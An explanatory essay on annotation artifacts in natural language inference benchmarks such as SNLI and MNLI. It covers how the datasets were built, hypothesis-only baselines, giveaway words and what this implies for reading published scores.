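# Annotation artifacts in language-understanding benchmarks: did high scores ever measure inference?

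## What were natural language inference tests meant to measure?

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from the way people wrote or labelled it, and that lets a system predict the correct answer without the skill the dataset was meant to test. The best-known cases come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From 2015, NLI was among the main tests of whether a computer system understands language. In 2018, several research groups reported that a simple program could get many of the answers right when given only one of the two sentences. How far this undermined the tests depends on what people had taken them to measure.

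### One premise, three hypotheses

Each natural language inference (NLI) example pairs a premise, which is assumed to be true, with a hypothesis. A system must label the hypothesis as entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, or contradiction if it is definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints a premise about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is an entailment, because the woman and the two men make three. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family is neutral, because the premise gives no motive. The hypothesis that she takes no money for any of her sticks is a contradiction, because she is selling them.

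Natural language inference was first called recognising textual entailment, the name of a series of public challenges that Ido Dagan and colleagues began in 2005. The challenges addressed a practical need in language applications. A question-answering program has to check whether the passage it found supports its answer, and a summariser has to check whether the summary follows from the document. In the preface to a workshop held that June, Dolan and Dagan observed that researchers were working on such shared problems of meaning separately for each application, and that the lack of a common evaluation made it hard to compare their methods. *Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2013) still described textual entailment as an applied framework for inference needs that many applications share.

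Others claimed much more for NLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites three such claims. Condoravdi and colleagues argued in 2003 that inference is a necessary measure of any language-understanding system, because it requires many distinct types of reasoning. Goldberg wrote in 2017 that solving NLI perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), which reports on a competition between NLI systems, says that a system must handle "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding" to do well. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) quotes a more guarded claim, made by MacCartney and Manning in 2008, that mastery of inference is a "necessary (if not sufficient)" condition of true understanding.

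These claims differ in what a system's success at inference would show. If inference is necessary for understanding, a system that fails at it does not understand, but one that succeeds may or may not. Goldberg's claim does allow a conclusion from success, but only from perfect success at the whole task, which covers anything that one sentence could imply about another. A dataset contains only the pairs that particular people wrote to particular instructions, and the quoted claims do not settle whether a score of 85 percent on those pairs is evidence of understanding.

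Part of the appeal of natural language inference (NLI) was that it tested whether a system understood sentences without also testing whether it could write them. When a translation program fails, it may have misinterpreted the source, or it may only have trouble producing sentences in the other language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that the only hard problem in NLI is representing what sentences mean, since the output is just a choice among three labels. Those meanings could still be as difficult as one liked, and could involve quantifiers, tense, belief, modality and ambiguity.

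### How the sentence pairs came about

The challenge sets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a much larger dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. The premises were captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 descriptions of some 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included a worked example about dogs, which turned out to encourage certain habits in the workers' writing.

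Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the three labels are almost equally common. The hypotheses are short, averaging about eight words compared with fourteen for the premises. Bowman and colleagues noticed that workers tended to write only enough to make the label clear.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, making five votes with the original author's label. A label with at least three votes became the gold label, which is treated as the correct answer when researchers score a system. About 2 percent of these pairs got no gold label, and the experiments excluded them. All five votes agreed on 58.3 percent of the pairs, and the gold label matched the author's label on 91.2 percent.

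SNLI's captions describe things a camera can see, so words about time, belief or obligation hardly matter there. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre dataset (MNLI) to widen the range. Its premises average 22 words and come from ten kinds of American English, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. As with SNLI, workers saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label, though the wording of the instructions varied slightly by genre. The 387 workers produced 433,000 pairs, with agreement figures almost identical to SNLI's. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a paper on large language models, still uses both datasets.

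### Two sentences, one photograph

Starting from captions solved a problem in earlier collections, where annotators had to decide whether two sentences described the same event before they could choose a label. Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The two sentences contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there were two boats. Either policy causes problems. If annotators don't assume a single event, almost no pairs are contradictions, apart from those involving sweeping universal statements. If they do, a sentence saying that Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the Supreme Court contradicts one saying that I had a sandwich for lunch, because no single event is both.

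The second policy is workable when both sentences have to caption the same photograph. A worker who reads about a dog lying in the grass can then assume that any dog in the hypothesis is the same dog. Bowman and colleagues said that this greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

It also changed what contradiction means. In SNLI, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both describe one photograph, so many more pairs count as contradictions than would in logic. One SNLI premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and its hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, although the same man could easily do both in one afternoon. The sentences conflict only on the unstated assumption that they describe the same picture. A worker who needed a definitely false sentence could therefore describe a different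 scene without denying any detail of the caption.

MNLI has no pictures. Its workers read a line of text and wrote sentences about the "situation or event" in it. Williams and colleagues saw no reason to assume that this approach would work on abstract government prose, and reported their surprise when it did. They took the high agreement as a sign that the workers applied a single definition of the task across genres. That seems fair, but people can agree on a definition that logicians would reject.

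### What should count as an inference?

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Language researchers have rarely tested systems against that standard. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, trace the definition used instead to Dagan and colleagues, who held that a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person reading the premise would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", given ordinary knowledge of the language and the world. Dagan and colleagues called this definition "clearly not mature yet".

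One pair that Bowman and colleagues discuss shows how ordinary judgment can differ from strict logic. The premise is that a race car driver leaps from a burning car, the hypothesis is that a race car driver is escaping danger, and the label is entailment. Ordinary readers will agree with the label, but the hypothesis does not strictly follow, because the driver may be leaping into the path of another car.

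In *Local Textual Inference* (2005), Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected to the loose definition almost at once. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski summarise the exchange, the three wanted to limit how much world knowledge may enter, and to separate what a sentence entails from what it only suggests. "Some of the guests left", for example, suggests that others stayed, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that everyone left. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should be natural for people without training in linguistics, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including what a sentence only suggests. The abstract of his lecture *Robust Textual Inference* (2006) describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes.

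Zaenen and colleagues' approach risks being unworkable, while Manning's risks being ill-defined. The field mostly followed Manning. The SNLI instructions asked workers to write a sentence that was "definitely" true, as in logic, but also let them draw on what they knew about the world, which strict logical inference does not allow. If the standard is whatever people would conclude, the labels are only as reliable as people's agreement about them.

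Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that agreement. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they discarded unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with 39 ratings each on average. If each pair had one true answer and the rest were noise, its ratings should cluster around a single point. For each pair, they compared how well a statistical model with one cluster and a model that allowed several predicted ten ratings they had held back. One cluster was enough for most pairs, but 20 percent had a substantial second cluster, which generally fit the held-back ratings too. In one case, people split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

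In a smaller study, the spread of ratings grew as raters saw more context, from single words to sentences to whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out that longer texts also take more effort, which alone could widen the spread.

Other disagreements are mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing (2020)* describes an attempt to collect inference labels in which workers disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, though usually only one label was correct. A majority vote can correct such mistakes, but it throws away information when more than one label is reasonable. The neutral label looks most exposed to both kinds of disagreement, since a reader has to think of a situation in which the hypothesis fails before choosing it over entailment. SNLI's annotators did agree least on neutral, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement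 that allows for chance) of 0.60, against 0.77 for contradiction.

Disagreement of this size means the highest meaningful score is somewhat below 100 percent, but it gives no reason to expect that a system could score well without drawing inferences.

### From a score to an ability

Machine learning researchers usually collect one set of examples and divide it. Bowman and colleagues set aside 550,152 SNLI pairs for training, 10,000 for adjusting systems during development and 10,000 for the final test, and made sure that no caption appeared in more than one part. A system that had merely memorised its training pairs would therefore do badly on the test. The division protects against little else, because the writers followed the same instructions and worked from the same kind of premise for all three parts. A habit of theirs that shows up in the training pairs will show up in the test pairs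 too.

MNLI has training data from five genres and test data from ten. Its "matched" test covers the five training genres, and its "mismatched" test covers the other five. The premises in the mismatched test come from different sources, but crowd workers still wrote the hypotheses for both tests on request, one for each label.

Researchers report accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the system's label matches the gold label. They compare it with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is 34.3 percent on SNLI, and 36.5 and 35.6 percent on MNLI's matched and mismatched tests. The baseline measures what a system can score while ignoring the input, but not what it could score by using the input in ways unrelated to inference.

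In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is said to measure. A vocabulary test in tiny print has lower construct validity than the same test in large print, because the score depends partly on eyesight. Researchers cannot measure inferential ability directly, so NLI tests use the number of correct labels as a proxy. Poliak and colleagues offer a minimum condition for this proxy, that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. At the start of 2018, researchers did not report as standard practice whether a dataset met this condition.

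### The scores by 2018

Meanwhile, scores had climbed quickly, as the percentages below show. ESIM, a neural network that aligns the words of the two sentences, was close to the best available in 2017.

| | SNLI | MNLI, two test sets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 36.5 and 35.6 | Williams and colleagues |
| Best of the systems that SNLI's makers tested, 2015 | 78.2 | – | Bowman and colleagues |
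| ESIM, 2017 | 86.7 | 72.3 and 72.1 | Williams and colleagues |
| Best published, early 2018 | 89.3 | 80.6 and 83.2 | Poliak and colleagues |
| Single annotator's match with gold label | 89.0 | 88.7 (both sets) | Williams and colleagues |

The best systems had matched a single human annotator's score on SNLI. If anything, the human score is too high, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the gold label.

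Researchers read these numbers as progress in understanding. In the 2017 competition, where every system had to turn each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two, all five teams beat the organisers' baseline, and the best single model reached 74.5 percent on the matched test. Scores barely fell on the unfamiliar genres, and Nangia and colleagues concluded that the systems had probably learned representations of sentence meaning that were reasonably independent of any one domain. Williams and colleagues credited SNLI with substantial advances in modelling, and worried mainly that it was becoming too easy to leave much room for telling strong systems apart. They built MNLI with harder and more varied premises, but collected the hypotheses in much the same way.

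## How many answers can be predicted without reading the premise?

An ordinary text classifier trained only on the hypotheses can label about two thirds of SNLI's test pairs correctly and a little over half of MNLI's. Always guessing the most common label gets about one third right on both. Researchers came to call this method the hypothesis-only baseline. Three papers made the result widely known in 2018, two years after a group of Stanford students found it in a class project.

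### Deleting the premises

The researcher removes the premises from the training pairs and trains a text classifier, the kind of program used to filter spam, on the hypotheses and their labels. The classifier learns which words and phrases tend to go with which label. The researcher then measures its accuracy on the test hypotheses, which it has not seen before, again without their premises. Accuracy no better than the majority baseline means the classifier found nothing useful in the hypotheses, while clearly higher accuracy means the wording of a hypothesis is related to its label.

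If the task really needs both sentences, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) gives the example of the hypothesis that two children are swimming in the pool. It is an entailment if the premise has two boys swimming in the pool, neutral if two girls are playing basketball, and a contradiction if two women are swimming in the pool. Under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe one photograph, many workers would call the basketball pair a contradiction, but the label still changes with the premise. Without a premise there is no right answer, which is why *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the prediction "ill-defined".

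Poliak and colleagues allow one exception, for systems that label a hypothesis correctly because they know something about the world. They accept that this could count as a kind of language understanding, though not quite in the spirit of NLI. For example, one dataset they examined, built from school science questions, includes the hypothesis that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, which a well-informed reader would accept under almost any premise. World knowledge is less often sufficient in SNLI, because its hypotheses describe particular scenes that may or may not have happened.

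The premise alone doesn't help a classifier predict the label, because each premise appears with all three labels. The hypotheses aren't balanced this way, so any habit a worker had when writing for a particular label could show up in the wording.

### A class project and three papers

*The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, January 2016) showed some of these tendencies early, in 100 random SNLI test pairs that Bowman tagged by hand. Nine hypotheses added a prepositional phrase, adjective or adverb to the premise, and eight of them were neutral. Three had the form "there is" or "there are" something, and all three were entailments. Bowman described these as popular strategies among the annotators, but did not test whether a program could guess labels from them.

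Three students, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman, found by accident that classifiers could label most SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. Their report, *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, tested whether giving a system the original photographs would help it label the pairs. Potts dates the project to 2016 in *Natural Language Inference*, his slides for a Stanford course. For comparison, the students also ran their classifiers on hypotheses alone, expecting them to score about 33 percent. A linear classifier that used single words and word pairs scored 62.1 percent (61.2 in another table of the same report), and a small neural network scored 64.6. A premise-only version scored 33 percent, as expected.

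With both sentences, the same two classifiers reached 71.8 and 73.3 percent, so the premise added only nine or ten points. Both were cut-down models that the students had trained quickly, and the best system of the time reached 86.3 percent. Still, Sitzmann and colleagues recognized that the dataset was at fault. They reported that its hypotheses lacked variety, and guessed that workers wrote entailed sentences in a predictable tone. Poliak and colleagues later cited the project in a footnote as having independently found the same result as theirs.

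Between March and May 2018, three papers reported that classifiers could predict many labels without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores 34.3. On MNLI it scored 53.9 percent on the matched set and 52.3 on the mismatched set, where always guessing the most common label scores about 35. Two other classifiers gave similar results, one of them a well-known NLI network modified to read only the hypothesis.

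InferSent is a neural network that reads a sentence in both directions and condenses it into a list of numbers. Poliak and colleagues removed the half that handles the premise, an idea that came from work on a story-completion test, where a classifier had done well without the story. The remaining model scored 69.0 percent on SNLI, and 55.5 and 55.2 percent on MNLI's two development sets, which they used because the MNLI test labels were not public. It beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

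Tsuchiya used the simplest program of the three, a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest:

score(label) = P(label) × P(word 1 | label) × P(word 2 | label) × …

P(label) is how common the label is in the training data, and P(word | label) is how common the word is among training hypotheses with that label. The calculation does not depend on word order and involves nothing like reasoning. This method scored 63.3 percent on SNLI. It correctly labeled 67.5 percent of the entailments, 61.4 percent of the neutral hypotheses and 60.8 percent of the contradictions, so the clues were spread across all three labels. The students had found a similar spread, with entailment the easiest.

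Tsuchiya frames his significance test in an unusual way, though this does not change the finding. His null hypothesis is that the label *can* be determined without the premise, and he counts a significant gain over the majority baseline as a failure to reject it. The usual null hypothesis would be that there is no gain, which the SNLI result rejects with a p-value of around 10^−202.

### How much of the data do the clues cover?

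Gururangan and colleagues write that more than half of MNLI, and even two thirds of SNLI, "can be classified correctly using annotation artifacts". That somewhat overstates the case, because random guessing gets one answer in three right. Suppose, as a crude model, that a classifier finds a reliable clue in a share *k* of the examples and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, so SNLI's 67 percent gives a *k* of about 50 percent, and MNLI's 53.9 percent gives about 31 percent. These figures are rough because real clues vary in reliability, but half is a fairer summary of SNLI than two thirds.

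That still changes how to interpret the published scores. The Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), which matches up words between the two sentences, scored 84.7 percent on SNLI when Gururangan and colleagues retrained it. This was 50 points above the majority baseline but fewer than 18 points above fastText trained on hypotheses alone. Poliak and colleagues recommended that researchers testing any system on SNLI or MNLI also report the results of a version that sees only the hypotheses.

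A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset has clues, but a score at chance does not show that it has none. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with an artificial version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't do better than chance, since identical inputs have three different answers, but a model that also gets the premise can score 100 percent by copying it.

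### The Easy and Hard subsets

To see how much the clues mattered to existing systems, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. The Easy subset contained the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and the Hard subset contained the rest. They then retrained three strong models on the full training data, with both sentences, and scored them on each subset. The models were DAM, ESIM and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), a newer model that compares the two sentences word by word. The figures are percentages of pairs labelled correctly.

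| Model | Test set | Full | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | SNLI | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | SNLI | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| DAM | MNLI matched | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | MNLI matched | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | MNLI matched | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| DAM | MNLI mismatched | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| ESIM | MNLI mismatched | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
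| DIIN | MNLI mismatched | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

The full score is an average of the other two, weighted by the size of each subset. For DAM on SNLI, 67 percent of the examples are Easy and 33 percent are Hard:

0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 61.9 + 22.9 = 84.8

The total of 84.8 is within a tenth of a point of the reported 84.7. Gururangan and colleagues observe that most of the models' success comes from Easy examples, which supply 61.9 of the 84.8 points, or 73 percent. But Easy examples are also 67 percent of the test, so a model that was equally good on both subsets would get 67 percent of its correct answers from them. The drop in accuracy from Easy to Hard is better evidence. It is 23 points for DAM on SNLI and almost 30 on MNLI's matched set.

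Tsuchiya made the same division with his own classifier and found even larger drops. He tested two simpler networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Accuracy fell from 87.8 to 57.8 percent for the network that read the two sentences separately, and from 90.1 to 65.6 percent for the one that read the hypothesis after the premise.

"Hard" means hard for one particular classifier, fastText, and a person might find a Hard example obvious. On the crude model above, about a quarter of the Easy examples are lucky guesses. Hard contains only the pairs that fastText got wrong, so fastText scores zero on it and the clues in it tend to point to the wrong label. A model that relies on the same clues will do worse on Hard than on data with no clues at all. The Hard score therefore probably understates such a model's ability somewhat, even if the full score overstates it.

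Even so, all three models got more than two thirds of SNLI's Hard examples right, which they could not have done from the clues fastText used. Gururangan and colleagues write that the models correctly classified "some" Hard examples, which understates the result.

They concluded that the success of NLI models to date "has been overestimated" and that the task remained "a hard open problem". The first claim is well supported if success means the distance between a model's score and the majority baseline, which is how researchers had generally presented it. They also say the models rely heavily on the artifacts, but the split into Easy and Hard examples doesn't show this by itself, because Easy examples may be easier for other reasons too. A 2022 experiment by Srikanth and Rudinger, summarised in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached the opposite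 conclusion about a later model. As for the task being a hard open problem, the scores in the table date from 2018, and by 2019 a newer model had reached 84.7 percent on SNLI's Hard subset, according to *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019).

### Stronger classifiers, slightly higher scores

That newer model was RoBERTa, a version of BERT, the network that Google released in late 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a very large amount of text. Such models start with far more knowledge of language than fastText, so they should find clues that word counts miss. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and got 71.8 percent on SNLI and 62.0 percent on each of the two MNLI sets. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, got 71.9 percent on SNLI with the same kind of model. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited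 Text* (2025), BERT scored 72 percent and naive Bayes 64 percent on a filtered version of SNLI.

| Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI | MNLI, two sets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 2016 | 62.1 | – | Sitzmann and colleagues |
| Small neural network, 2016 | 64.6 | – | Sitzmann and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, 2018 | 63.3 | – | Tsuchiya |
| fastText, 2018 | 67.0 | 53.9 and 52.3 | Gururangan and colleagues |
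| InferSent without premises, 2018 | 69.0 | 55.5 and 55.2 | Poliak and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | 71.8 | 62.0 and 62.0 | Nie and colleagues |

Kavumba and colleagues also report 90.1 percent for hypothesis-only RoBERTa on MNLI, and present it as a sign that the dataset is far worse than anyone had thought. That figure is hard to believe, because it is 28 points above the result Nie and colleagues got with the same family of model and almost equal to the 90.8 percent that RoBERTa scores with both sentences. A mistake in the experiment seems more likely than a flaw that large in the dataset.

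On SNLI, a large pretrained network scores only about eight points higher than a method that counts words. Most of the usable signal seems to lie in the choice of individual words, and better classifiers have added little. The clues in MNLI look subtler, since RoBERTa scored eight points higher than fastText there, compared with five on SNLI. Which examples count as Easy or Hard depends on the classifier used to divide them, so the Hard subsets in different papers are not interchangeable.

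Given both the premise and the hypothesis, RoBERTa scored 92.6 percent on SNLI and 90.8 percent on MNLI's matched set. The premise therefore added about 21 points on SNLI and 29 on MNLI. In 2018, DAM with both sentences scored 18 points higher on each dataset than fastText with only the hypothesis.

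## Where did the clues in the data come from?

Most of the clues in SNLI and MNLI came from the task of writing the hypotheses. Many workers used the same few methods to write a hypothesis for each label. Each method tended to produce certain words, so the hypotheses for the three labels ended up with different vocabularies. Datasets built in other ways can also contain clues, though of different kinds.

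### Ranking words by label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's share of the word's occurrences and the label's share of the whole dataset. PMI is zero when the word is as common under that label as elsewhere. With three equally common labels, it cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10 in natural logarithms.

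Rare words are a problem for this measure, because a word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, gets the maximum score by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating the scores, a step called add-100 smoothing.

Here is an example with invented counts. Suppose "asleep" occurs 20 times in entailments, 80 times in neutral hypotheses and 900 times in contradictions, while "hammock" occurs nine times, always in contradictions. The labels are equally common. The PMI of each word with contradiction is:

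| | Without smoothing | With add-100 smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| asleep | log [ (900/1,000) ÷ 1/3 ] = log 2.70 = 0.99 | log [ (1,000/1,300) ÷ 1/3 ] = log 2.31 = 0.84 |
| hammock | log [ (9/9) ÷ 1/3 ] = log 3 = 1.10 | log [ (109/309) ÷ 1/3 ] = log 1.06 = 0.06 |

Without smoothing, "hammock" ranks above "asleep". Smoothing cuts the score for "hammock" almost to zero but barely changes the score for "asleep", so the top-ranked words are both informative and reasonably common.

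### The giveaway words

The words at or near the top of Gururangan and colleagues' lists for the two datasets suggest what the writers were doing.

| Label | Typical words | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | Replace a specific word (dog, guitar, beach) with a general one |
| Entailment | some, at least, various; person, human | Make an exact number vague, or leave out a person's sex |
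| Neutral | tall, sad, popular; first, favorite, most | Add a plausible detail that the premise does not settle |
| Neutral | because | Add a cause or purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing | Deny the premise outright |
| Contradiction | sleeping, naked | Name a state that rules out any activity, or any clothing |
| Contradiction | cat | Swap the animal, since many of the photographs show dogs |

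These methods all produce correct examples. A sleeping man does contradict a running man, and the only problem is that so many writers chose sleep. Poliak and colleagues found that three of the ten words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI refer to sleeping, and four more ("nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") express absence. Either choice can contradict nearly any caption of people doing something, so the writer doesn't have to think about the details of the scene. Poliak and colleagues point out that the task didn't guide workers towards less obvious sentences or reward them for writing any.

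The same habits appear in phrases. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's training data. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86 percent of them in contradictions. Phrases associated with the neutral label include "going to", "waiting for" and "is winning", which describe intentions and outcomes that a caption seldom reports.

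Even so, each word appears in little of the data. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* analyses a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, in which "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times. Of those occurrences, 84 percent are in contradictions, but they account for roughly 3 percent of the contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues took the low frequencies as a sign that workers used many different methods. A hypothesis-only classifier has to combine many such clues to reach 67 percent accuracy.

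### Long neutral sentences, short entailments

Hypothesis length is also a clue. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60 percent of the entailments have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues report that about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A program that only counted words could therefore label the longest and shortest hypotheses correctly about half the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The pattern is weaker in MNLI, perhaps because its genres vary more.

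The methods in the table would produce this difference, because a neutral sentence has to add something to the premise, while an entailment only has to keep part of it. In 8.8 percent of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the neutral and contradictory hypotheses, which suggests that some workers wrote entailments by deleting words from the caption. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this copying, but it can detect that the resulting sentence is short.

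### Two dogs in a field

The SNLI instructions illustrated each label with a sentence about the same caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." As Bowman and colleagues reproduce them, the three examples were:

- for a definitely true caption, "There are animals outdoors";
- for one that might be true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick";
- for a definitely false one, "The pets are sitting on a couch".

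The first example contains two of the strongest entailment clues, "animals" and "outdoors", and drops the number of dogs. It also uses the "there are" form that Bowman noticed among entailments in 2016. The second adds a purpose, catching a stick. The third moves the dogs indoors and gives them an activity they can't do while running, and "couch" is a clue for contradiction in SNLI. The lengths also fit the pattern, at four, eight and seven words.

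Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the example had probably primed the workers to write certain kinds of sentences. The resemblance between the example and the workers' sentences doesn't prove this alone, since the researchers who wrote the instructions may have chosen the same easy sentences that the workers would have written anyway.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from 14 other datasets, most of them for question answering and none for NLI. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's instructions appeared in 73 percent of the examples given there and in about 60 percent of the data that workers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36 percent of the instruction examples asked for somebody's name in nearly the same words, as did almost 60 percent of the collected questions.

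They also asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of these tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, 68 percent of those written with examples used the pattern "how long", against 38 percent of those written without. For the other task, the share using the most common pattern was 32 percent with examples and 8 percent without. The study is small, and graduate students are not crowd workers, but the effect is large in both tasks. The 38 percent also shows how much people converge on one wording without seeing examples.

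Priming can't explain every clue in SNLI. The example sentences about dogs don't contain "nobody" or "no" or describe anyone sleeping, yet negation and sleep are among the strongest signs of contradiction. It seems more likely that many workers found the same quick answer. Bowman and colleagues' FAQ for workers warned them not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. But a worker could follow that rule and still use the same idea, such as somebody sleeping, for many captions.

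### Ten datasets, three ways of building them

If the writing task caused the clues, datasets whose hypotheses weren't written for the task should have fewer of them. The ten datasets Poliak and colleagues studied allow a rough comparison. People wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MNLI. For five others, researchers took hypotheses from existing text or generated them by program, and people only judged how each hypothesis related to its premise. The remaining three are automatic conversions of datasets made for other language tasks.

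The gain in the table is the hypothesis-only model's accuracy minus the majority baseline. The last column, calculated from the same figures, gives the share of the baseline's errors that the model avoided. This share makes the datasets easier to compare, since some have two labels and others three, and the most common label covers 34 to 85 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority baseline | Gain | Errors avoided |
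|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People wrote the hypotheses* | | | | | |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 53% |
| MNLI (matched) | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 31% |
| *People judged the pairs* | | | | | |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 | 16% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 | 13% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 | 0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 | 0 |
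| *Automatic conversion* | | | | | |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 | 61% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 | 9% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

SNLI and MNLI show large gains, as expected, but Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by how the datasets were built. Two of the five judged datasets show gains and three show none. Gains on the converted datasets range from none to a large one on SPR, where the model avoided a larger share of errors than on SNLI and beat the best published result (80.6 percent) for systems that read both sentences.

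SPR's hypotheses come from templates that attribute a property to someone or something in the premise, such as being sentient or aware of the event, so its clues have nothing to do with how people write. The model, which saw only the hypotheses, correctly accepted that "experts" were sentient and rejected the same claim about "the campaign". Poliak and colleagues allow an exception for this kind of world knowledge, but it still lets a system pass the test without the premise.

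In FN+, the clue is bad grammar. Its makers replaced a word in each premise with a supposed paraphrase, and wrong replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues inspected 200 hypotheses. Among those the model had labelled correctly, 88 percent of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those not entailed. Nearly all of the model's gain came from the pairs that were not entailed.

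The four datasets with no gain may still contain clues. Each has 10,000 pairs or fewer, while the six with gains have 25,000 or more. On each of the four, the model gave every hypothesis the most common label, which a neural network may also do when it has too little data to learn from. This comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a dataset's size from the effect of how it was built.

Two of the four datasets almost certainly contain clues. One DPR hypothesis is that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves, which a person could reject without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues remark that DPR's construction should especially suit a hypothesis-only approach, yet their model did no better than chance. For SICK, Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier, who found that features such as negation were highly predictive of the label.

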